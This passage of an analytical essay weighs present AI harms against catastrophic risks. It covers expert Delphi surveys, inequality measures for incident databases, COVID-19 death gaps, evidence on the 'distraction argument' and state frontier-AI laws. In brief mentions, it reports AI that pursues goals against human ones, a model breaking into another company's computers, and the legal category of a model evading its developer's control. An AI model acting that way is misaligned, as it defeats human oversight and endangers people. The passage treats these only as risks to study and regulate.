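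His argument begins with a case that involves no risk. Suppose one person is alive now and two people will live in the far future, but which two depends on what we do. In the table below, 0 stands for an okay life, 1 for a great one, and a dash for someone who never exists.

| Outcome | Present person | Future person 1 | Future person 2 | Future person 3 | Future person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
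| Help the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Help the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The imaginary outcome contains the same people as the top row. One of them is better off and nobody is worse off, so it is better than helping the present. It also contains two great lives and one okay life, like the middle row. If it makes no difference which people have which lives, those two outcomes are equally good, so helping the future is better than helping the present. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of these two principles or deny that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.

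Wilkinson then adds risk in small steps. He starts with a certainty of great future lives, and each step lowers the probability very slightly while making the possible lives vastly better. Each step is an improvement unless a tiny drop in probability can sometimes cancel a gain of any size. After enough steps, the chance of a better future is only 1 in 1,000, and by transitivity the gamble is still better than the certain benefit to the present.

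He can reach the same conclusion from people's prospects. If a fantastic life is good enough, a 1-in-1,000 chance of one is a better prospect for each future person than a guaranteed great life. The gamble then improves every future person's prospects without making anyone in the present worse off, so it is hard to deny that it is better than the guarantee.

Another proof uses separability, the principle that a comparison of two options should not depend on people whom neither option affects, such as the ancient Egyptians. Fleurbaey's egalitarian measure violates this principle because it counts the dead. Wilkinson also extends his results to efforts that prevent extinction and so enlarge the future population. Several of these proofs also assume that adding one extremely well-off person to an outcome that is otherwise an improvement does not make it worse overall.

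None of the early steps involves weighing a trivial loss against a grave one. In the table, the present person's loss is the same size as each future person's gain, and the step that introduces risk improves every future person's prospects. So someone who thinks that no number of headaches is worse than a death has no special reason to object to any one step. To avoid the conclusion, they would probably have to reject transitivity, which critics say limited aggregation violates anyway.

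The results show that some possible choice favors the far future, with gains as large as the proof requires. They do not show that any real AI project offers gains that large, and Wilkinson suggests that doubters should argue about the facts, as Thorstad does. The results are also about which option is better, while Curran's argument is about duty, so she could accept all of Wilkinson's principles, agree that the research would do more good, and still hold that Arthur must treat the ten patients.

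## How AI harms are spread: incident records, expert surveys and past disasters

In the hypothetical society, we assume that Harm A affects 4,000 poor claimants and Harm B affects everyone. With real AI systems, people who rank the risks differently often disagree about who gets hurt. If present harms are mostly small losses spread across millions of users, they are more like the nuisance in Harm C than the benefits fault in Harm A, and prioritarians and opponents of aggregation have less reason to rank them first. If a catastrophe would kill mainly poor people, those who see talk of catastrophe as a distraction from injustice also have a reason to worry about it.

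### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 people from 37 countries took part. The study covered 24 risks from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

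For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

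| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The differences in average severity are too small for the order to mean much. Neither unfair discrimination nor "unequal performance across groups", which covers AI that works less well for some people than for others, was in the top five. Even with precautions, though, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Concentration of power, which the study defined to include an unfair distribution of benefits, came fourth, and 23.5% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns. So the experts took distribution seriously, but they focused more on who controls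 a whole society than on unfair decisions about individuals, such as a computer wrongly rejecting someone's application.

Averaging severity scores treats every step on the scale as equal, so the result can rank risks differently from expected harm. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of killing a million people and otherwise does minor damage, while another is certain to kill 99, which counts as "substantial". The first averages 2.6 and the second 3.0, although the first has an expected death toll of 200,000. This may have affected the actual ranking. AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones did not make the top five, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information.

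Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was most exposed to each risk. On nearly every risk, the median exposure rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", people affected by AI decisions whether or not they use AI. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. The experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. This supports the critics' complaint that AI endangers people who don't control it.

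The study does not show that poor people or minorities are more exposed, because it compared roles, such as AI user, rather than social groups, and rich and poor people can have the same role. Some experts raised such differences in their comments. One expected speakers of languages with little training data to suffer disproportionately, and another thought the global south was very vulnerable to the concentration of AI resources in the north. However, only two of the 211 participants whose region was recorded came from Africa.

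### Lost pay and lost lives

One expert on the panel described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, which makes them less likely to receive transplants. The expert supposed that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. The expert also thought that companies' losses from AI that works better for some people than others could easily exceed $100 million worldwide. The study's scale rates a loss of that size as "severe" but up to 99 deaths as only "substantial", so small losses across many firms could together outrank dozens of deaths.

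The expert also asked what to compare the formula with. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, so abandoning the formula might not save them.

Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the threshold for catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A loss of $12.50 to each of eight billion people would also reach it. Someone who accepts limited aggregation could add up the engineers' losses, since a year's pay matters a great deal to most people, but would probably deny that any number of $12.50 losses could outweigh a death.

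If the two thresholds for catastrophe are treated as equivalent, they imply a value of $100,000 per death, less than a hundredth of the $11.8 million used by the US Department of Transportation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Their best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Some experts may have had financial losses in mind, so this result does not mean that each of those risks has at least a 10% chance of causing a million deaths.

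### A measure of concentration

Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income and close to one when a single person in a large population has all of it. It can also measure how unevenly a harm falls. Suppose four people lose 0, 0, 2 and 8 units. Counting from the smallest loss to the largest, the first two people bear none of the total, the first three bear 20%, and all four bear 100%. Plotting these shares against the share of people counted so far gives the Lorenz curve. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under it:

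$$G=1-2\times\tfrac14\,(0+0+0.1+0.6)=0.65.$$

The numbers in brackets are the average heights of the curve over each quarter of the population. If each of the four people lost 2.5 units, the curve would be a straight diagonal and $G$ would be zero.

In the hypothetical society, the Gini coefficient of losses is 0.996 for Harm A, 0.004 for Harm C, and 0.002 for Harm B if the catastrophe happens. The coefficient identifies A as the concentrated harm, but it barely distinguishes a catastrophe from a nuisance because it ignores the size of the losses. It also ignores how well off the victims were, so even a perfect measure of concentration across people could not rank harms by itself.

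### What two studies of incident records measured

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Gini coefficient to records of AI incidents. It used 816 annotations from AIAAIC, an open database of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. In each annotation, an expert recorded which group an incident harmed and how.

They ranked nine groups by how severe harm to each was supposed to be, from artists at the bottom, through workers in fifth place and vulnerable groups in seventh, to the general public at the top. For each type of harm, they plotted the groups' ranks against the cumulative share of annotations and took the area under the curve as the score, which they call AIH. This area simplifies to

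$$\text{AIH}=\frac{\bar r-\tfrac12}{9},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rank of the groups that the annotations name. The score therefore shows how high the harmed groups stand in the chosen order, and it is a poor guide to how concentrated the harm is.

| Groups harmed | AIH |
|---|---|
| Artists only | 0.06 |
| Workers only | 0.50 |
| All nine groups equally | 0.50 |
| Vulnerable groups only | 0.72 |
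| General public only | 0.94 |

A harm that falls entirely on workers scores the same as one that falls equally on every group, and a harm to the general public scores highest. Political and economic harms came first at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73, and financial and business harms came last at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention. But political harms score highly because the annotations mostly list the government and the general public, the two groups at the top of the order.

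They say that their order of groups is only an illustration and that users can choose their own. The score for political and economic harms can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on the order. The ranking of harms stayed almost the same when they swapped up to five pairs of neighboring groups. That is a mild test, because treating harm to vulnerable groups as the most serious and harm to the general public as the least would change the order much more.

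The raw counts are more informative about victims. Among human rights harms, 40 annotations were for vulnerable groups and 39 were for users. Among physical harms, 22 were for vulnerable groups and 14 were for users. These counts fit the claim that AI often hurts people who are already disadvantaged. However, an annotation can cover one person or thousands, and a vulnerable person may also be a user.

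Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident's severity for ten types of harm. Each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm inferred from the description. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once, so it can combine all three ratings.

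For each type of harm, they counted the incidents at each of five severity levels and measured how unevenly the counts were spread. If $a_{is}$ is the number of incidents at level $i$ for the $s$-th kind of rating, and $\bar a_s$ is the average over the five levels, one of their main indices is

$$R=\frac{1}{2\cdot 3\cdot 5^2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{(a_{is}-a_{js})^2}{\bar a_s^2}}.$$

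If every incident had the same severity level for all three ratings, the count at that level would be five times the average and the other counts would be zero. $R$ would then be $8\times5\sqrt3/150$, or 0.462, whether the incidents were all trivial or all catastrophic.

Environmental harm came first with 0.461 because nearly all incidents had the same environmental rating, the mildest of the five levels. Harm from malicious content, such as hate speech, came last with 0.359, although its direct ratings leaned furthest toward the severe end. A funder who used this ranking to set priorities would start with the type of harm that the incidents had hardly caused.

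Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher index does not mean that a harm is more severe or more common, or that it affects more people, though they suggest the highest-ranked types may deserve a closer look. Their indices measure concentration across severity levels, so they cannot show whether a few people bear most of the harm or whether those people were poor. The tracker has fields for who was harmed and how many people, but the indices do not use them.

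### What incident databases miss

An incident usually enters a database because someone noticed it and someone else published it. Journalists are more likely to report on a famous company or a victim who can speak to the press than on a farmer whose loan application an algorithm rejected. A case reported only in a local newspaper in a language the database's editors cannot read may never be recorded. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to extract incidents from the news. Vei and colleagues note that the monitor does not consistently identify who was harmed, especially in complex or underreported cases.

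Many victims also do not know that an AI system harmed them. For example, the patients whom the American hospital software passed over could not see how it scored others. Slow changes are also hard to record as incidents. Only 24 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents (1.6%) come under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Yet the Delphi experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, and these included inequality and unemployment, concentration of power, and environmental damage.

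These gaps can distort the picture in opposite directions. Leaving out slow, widespread harms makes AI's damage look more concentrated than it is, while missing victims who have little access to journalists or lawyers makes the damage seem to fall less heavily on the disadvantaged. Vei and colleagues deleted up to 80% of their annotations at random and found that the types of harm ranked highest and lowest did not change. This suggests the dataset is large enough, but the test cannot detect either bias, because the harms missing from a database are not a random sample.

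To show who bears a harm, a record would need the number of people exposed, the number of victims, how much each victim lost and how well off each was beforehand. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly accuses 100 of 4,000 claimants and 900 of a million comfortable people. Nine out of ten victims are comfortable, but a claimant is about 28 times as likely to be wrongly accused (2.5% against 0.09%).

An investigator would also need to know how many people officials would have wrongly accused without the software, and whether several systems had harmed the same families. An agency could collect much of this information by keeping results for everyone it scores, including people who never complain, and linking those results to data on income, disability and ethnicity. But those records would be sensitive, and the agency could misuse them.

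### Who died of COVID-19

A virus that anyone can catch can still harm some groups much more than others. COVID-19 deaths in England are good evidence of this, because England registers practically every death along with the person's address. In May 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics reported that the age-adjusted rate of deaths with COVID-19 between March 1 and April 17 was 55.1 per 100,000 people in the most deprived tenth of areas, compared with 25.3 in the least deprived tenth.

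Poor areas have higher death rates in ordinary times too. Deaths from all causes in the same weeks were 229.2 per 100,000 in the most deprived areas and 122.1 in the least deprived. Without the COVID-19 deaths, the rates were 174.1 and 96.8. The most deprived areas therefore had 1.8 times the death rate of the least deprived from other causes and 2.2 times from COVID-19. COVID-19 deaths largely followed an existing inequality and made it somewhat worse. People in poor areas more often had jobs they could not do from home, crowded housing, and illnesses that made infection more dangerous. Part of the gap may also exist because the first wave hit some large cities especially hard.

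Age affected the risk of dying from COVID-19 much more than deprivation did. Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds and 15% of infected 85-year-olds. So whether the worst off suffered most depends partly on whether the worst off are people with few years left to live or people who have lived only a few years.

Age also helps explain why the poorest countries did not suffer the most recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the usual number) in 2020 and 2021. Only 4% were in low-income countries, which have around 9% of the world's population. Their people are much younger on average, although many of these countries also have poor death records. The 1918 influenza, by contrast, killed many young adults. Murray and colleagues found in 2006 that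 its death rates varied more than thirtyfold between places, and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that 96% of the deaths in a similar modern pandemic would occur in developing countries.

### Pandemics and attacks that AI makes possible

If someone used AI to design a virus, many of the causes of inequality in England would probably apply again. Delivery drivers and care workers would still have to leave home, and rich countries would probably get vaccines first, as they did in 2021. But the virus might also be deadly to young people, and poor countries would then lose the protection their young populations gave them against COVID-19.

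The deadlier a disaster is, the less death rates can differ between groups, because no group's rate can exceed 100%. If 30% of better-off people die, poor people can die at up to 3.3 times that rate, but if 80% die, the limit is 1.25 times. Death rates can still differ in any disaster short of extinction. A catastrophe that killed five billion people, the threshold Shulman and Thornley use, could leave about three billion survivors, most of them from the richer half of the world.

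COVID-19 is a weaker guide to an attack on electricity, water or payment systems. Savings and a generator would help a rich household through a long power cut, while a poor patient who relied on an oxygen machine at home might die. But a subsistence farmer without a bank account might lose less than an office worker in a city that depends on software for its water and food. Unlike a natural pandemic, an attack can also be aimed at a chosen target.

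Unequal death rates can also change how a catastrophe affects the ranking of risks. Suppose Harm B is a pandemic that still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, but kills 10% of the million and 20% of claimants, roughly the same ratio as in England. If we count only deaths, each claimant's expected loss is 0.004 units and everyone else's is 0.005. A utilitarian therefore counts less expected harm per claimant, even though each claimant is twice as likely to die, but an ex post prioritarian who uses square roots gives each claimant's risk about 26% more weight than anyone else's.

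This pandemic's total expected harm is 5,016, about an eighth of Harm A's. The two would be equal only if the pandemic had about a 1-in-125 chance of happening. A claimant who considered only their own prospects would want the benefits system repaired first, however likely the pandemic was. Even if it were certain, their 20% chance of losing 20 units would be an expected loss of 4, compared with the 10 they lose to the faulty system.

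## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention and money from present harms

A claimant who wants the benefits system repaired first has no reason to object to work on catastrophes unless that work delays the repair. It would in the hypothetical society, because the budget covers only one harm. Real newspapers, donors and legislatures also have limits, but they do not share a single budget, and alarm about AI can attract money and interest that would otherwise have gone to subjects other than AI.

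Roytburg and Miller call the critics' worry the "Distraction Argument". It holds that a focus on improbable but enormous risks uses up talent, funding and attention that would otherwise go to harms AI is already doing, many of them to marginalized communities. This is a claim about what would have happened without the warnings, so showing that catastrophe gets more money than discrimination does not prove it. It also means something different for each resource:

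- **Public attention:** people who hear warnings about extinction worry less about present harms, or hear less about them, than they otherwise would.
- **Research funding:** donors, companies and governments give less to work on present harms than they would have given if nobody had asked them to prevent a catastrophe.
- **Legislative time:** bills on present harms fail or wait because legislators are busy with catastrophe.

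The amount of protection lost also matters. Suppose the hypothetical society is about to repair the benefits system when a new donor offers to pay for preventing Harm B. The publicity leads other donors to cut back, which leaves some claimants unprotected. An ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots ranks A above B, by 5,239 to 3,545, but should still welcome the new donor unless more than about 2,700 of the 4,000 claimants lose their protection. A utilitarian would welcome the donor even if all 4,000 lost it. People with different rankings can therefore agree to fund both kinds of work when one takes little from the other, although someone who compares claims one pair at a time would object if even one claimant lost protection.

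Some critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry about extinction. They accept that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But they note that companies show strong concern about present harms, which can damage their brands.

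### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024, all in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in Study 2.

One group read five headlines and opening texts that presented AI as an existential threat. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers to society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences between the groups would come from the content and not the writing style.

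Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they were asked how capable AI was of causing each of them. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that the question mixed probability with seriousness, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions. If extinction warnings distract people, those who read them should give immediate risks lower ratings. The table shows how much the warnings changed the ratings.

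| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: both results in the top row and the increase of 0.18 below them. The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in Study 1, more capable of causing immediate harm too. If the warnings had distracted people from immediate harm, the opposite would be expected.

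Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. In Study 3, which used the same question with more people, the score rose slightly. Study 3's p-values suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale is unlikely. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so the experiments are consistent with a slight distraction but not a large one.

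People who had just read about extinction still thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones. Participants also rated the two about equally for impact, whereas someone ranking by expected harm would put the impact of extinction far above that of job losses or misinformation. The ten-point scale may have hidden part of the difference, but the answers do not suggest that the public ranks risks by multiplying probability by size.

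These experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants could rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. The experiments also added headlines about extinction without removing any others, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story. Finally, the answers people gave after reading five headlines cannot show the effects of months of news coverage.

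*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reaches a similar conclusion. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against the simple claim that concern about catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such concern affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

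### Money

Manifund, a website for charitable funding, lists 13 AI safety funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their donations in 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The $409 million is more than ten times the annual spending that Greaves and MacAskill reported for the same funder in 2021. The 13 expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this includes $1 billion that Coefficient was allocating to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Many of the numbers are Manifund's best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

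A comparable total for AI ethics or civil-rights work is hard to find. The largest pooled effort with a published budget is probably Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that promised $500 million over five years, according to The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity*. That averages $100 million a year, but the money also covers subjects such as education and journalism. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the coalition made its first awards, totaling $8 million, in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call. The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title reports that one grant of $500,000 went to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on civil rights and civil liberties.

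Safety work therefore seems to receive much more charitable money than work on present harms. Showing that it takes money from that work would require knowing what the donors would have funded instead. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. In October 2026 it said that it would by default donate its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. If Coefficient spent less on AI safety, the money might well go to people at risk of malaria, and civil-rights groups might get none of it. That possibility fits Hupfer's worry about abandoning people in low-income countries better than the usual complaint about algorithmic bias.

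Much of the money is also restricted to one purpose. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's program for founding new safety organizations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Work on catastrophe and work on present harms compete more directly for funding at the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" program covers both the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. But by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the program's grants, so outsiders could not see how it divided the money.

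### Researchers

Safety research has not displaced ethics research at major conferences. Among the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from 2020 to 2025, 2,874 used only safety vocabulary, 2,959 used only ethics vocabulary, and 609 used both. The sample may overrepresent ethics because two of the 12 conferences specialize in it.

Safety specialists wrote with each other in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics specialists did so in a similar share of theirs, 68.2%. Among pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% are connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assign the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

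They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are random. Nearly any network with a few very prolific authors would produce a similar figure.

None of these figures shows that safety draws researchers away from ethics. The separation between the fields could even mean that few researchers switch. A better study would follow researchers' careers to see whether people left work on fairness for work on catastrophe and whether anyone replaced them.

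### Congress after the extinction warnings

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought extinction warnings to people who had never heard them. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman who had introduced bills on AI oversight, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him what was going on, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. If such warnings take legislative time away from present harms, bills on those harms should have done worse after the resignation.

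Critics disagreed about what warnings of extinction were crowding out. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* focused more on the neglect of disasters short of extinction, many of which would still be catastrophes. People who feared extinction thought their subject was the neglected one. Nate Soares, who had been warning about it for years, said that the message "never broke containment until now".

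Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the claim that companies talk about extinction to distract people from near-term harms. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but even sincere warnings can take up time that a committee could spend on present harms.

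Several bills on present harms were stalled that autumn, but their problems had started earlier. In April the Democratic-controlled Michigan Senate passed bills to restrict addictive social media feeds and children's use of chatbots. The Republican-controlled state House had not voted on them by mid-October, according to WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026). In June the US House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 to 117. The package left out a duty of care that senators considered essential, so a conflict with the Senate was already likely, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

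Congress had also failed for years to pass bills on chatbots, including several that followed testimony from parents whose children had killed themselves. Critics blamed donations from technology companies, according to CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*.

Bills on catastrophe did not become law either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards existed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law to slow development, which some safety experts thought too weak. Both were still proposals on December 1, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Even Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* attributes the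 lack of legislation to lawmakers' fear of losing ground to China, a fear that can block a law on biased software as easily as a ban on superintelligence.

This counts somewhat against the distraction claim, because the obstacles to bills on present harms existed before the warnings and also affected bills on catastrophe. But the test is weak because it covers only three months, with a national election in the middle, and nobody knows whether some of the stalled bills would have advanced if Coxon had said nothing.

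The next Congress should provide better evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats and outside groups planned to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Committees will have to divide their hearings between these subjects and others. The number of hearings and votes on each subject would be more direct evidence of how Congress spends its time than any survey.

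### Shared measures and remaining conflicts

Some campaigners refuse to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm. In September the Future of Life Institute invited the leaders of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of labor unions, and a large teachers' union to speak at an assembly in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*.

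Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to use for both present harms and catastrophic risks. Once companies have staff who record failures and a regulator to report to, they can use the same channel to report a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and a model that broke into another company's computers. Independent audits can also serve both aims, since auditors need access to the system and its records in either case. Although nobody could sue after human extinction, liability rules might make companies more careful about catastrophes, and they would help people whom AI has already injured.

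Whether these measures help with present harms depends on what the law requires companies to report and auditors to examine. The Chicago Crusader's *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now* objects that the audits Illinois will require cover only catastrophe. Testing whether a model can help design a virus will not reveal that a lender's software rejects Black applicants more often. Each test takes time and different expertise, so the two aims still compete for auditors.

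A pause on advanced AI would also do little for many current victims. The Dutch tax office used a simple risk-scoring model years before ChatGPT existed, and a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, as Müller and Spielkamp do, that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. It proposes ways this might happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

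The sharpest conflict may be over federal laws that override state ones. Congress could pass strict rules on catastrophic risk and, in the same bill, override state laws against biased hiring software. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the federal FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than its own rules. If it overrode stronger state laws too, people could lose protections they already had in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

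## How laws and safety policies combine totals with protection for individuals and groups

Several American states use separate laws to prevent disasters and to protect minorities. Their laws on the most powerful AI models apply to harms above a certain size, whoever suffers them, while their civil-rights laws forbid treating some groups worse than others, even when the total harm is small. Regulators of factories and radiation have long combined the two aims in a single rule, and a similar rule could work for AI.

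### Thresholds for large harms

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

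- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same numbers and the same list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a much higher threshold.

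| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial damage | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
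| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws. The framework uses the lower legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

None of the three state laws limits how much risk a company may impose. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they choose the thresholds themselves. They must also report serious incidents. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits as well, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What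 is California's AI safety law* estimates that only about five to eight companies currently fall under California's law.

The thresholds are based on the number of victims, but they do not rank risks by expected harm. A 1-in-10 chance of killing 45 people (4.5 expected deaths) falls outside the definition, while a 1-in-100 chance of killing 60 (0.6 expected deaths) could fall within it. The state laws also treat $1 billion of damage as equivalent to 50 deaths, or $20 million per death, which is more than the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021.

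### A grave harm below every threshold

Suppose the faulty benefits system in Harm A runs on a frontier model. It wrongly reclaims $20,000 from each of the 4,000 claimants, and 40 of them (1%) die because they can no longer afford medicine or heating. None of the million comfortable people is worse off.

This case falls below all four thresholds. It involves fewer than 50 deaths and a financial loss of $80 million, less than a tenth of what the state laws require. Even if 400 claimants died, the state laws would probably not apply, because software that miscalculates what people owe has not escaped anyone's control, and an honest error is not theft. The deaths also might not count as a single incident. The developer would have to report even one death caused by loss of control of the model, but here the office using the model kept control of it.

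OpenAI's framework excludes the case for further reasons. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five conditions. One is that the harm could not have happened in that way, or on that scale, without advanced AI, but officials were wrongly reclaiming benefits long before frontier models existed. Another is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas a government can at least repay the money.

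OpenAI says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards address lesser harms. New York's law leaves duties under other laws in place. These are good answers if some other rule protects the claimants. They need a law that covers decisions by public offices. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 10 would not help them much, because the list of conduct would still leave them out.

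### Rules about who bears the harm

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition resembles expected harm and does not mention who suffers. But before adding a use of AI to the Act's "high-risk" list, the European Commission must consider whether the harm could fall disproportionately on a particular group, and whether the people affected depend on the AI system's result or are vulnerable because of their economic or social circumstances.

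Software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits is already on the list. Before using it, a benefits office must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment and send the results to the regulator. The office has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face
- how humans will oversee the system
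- what the office will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

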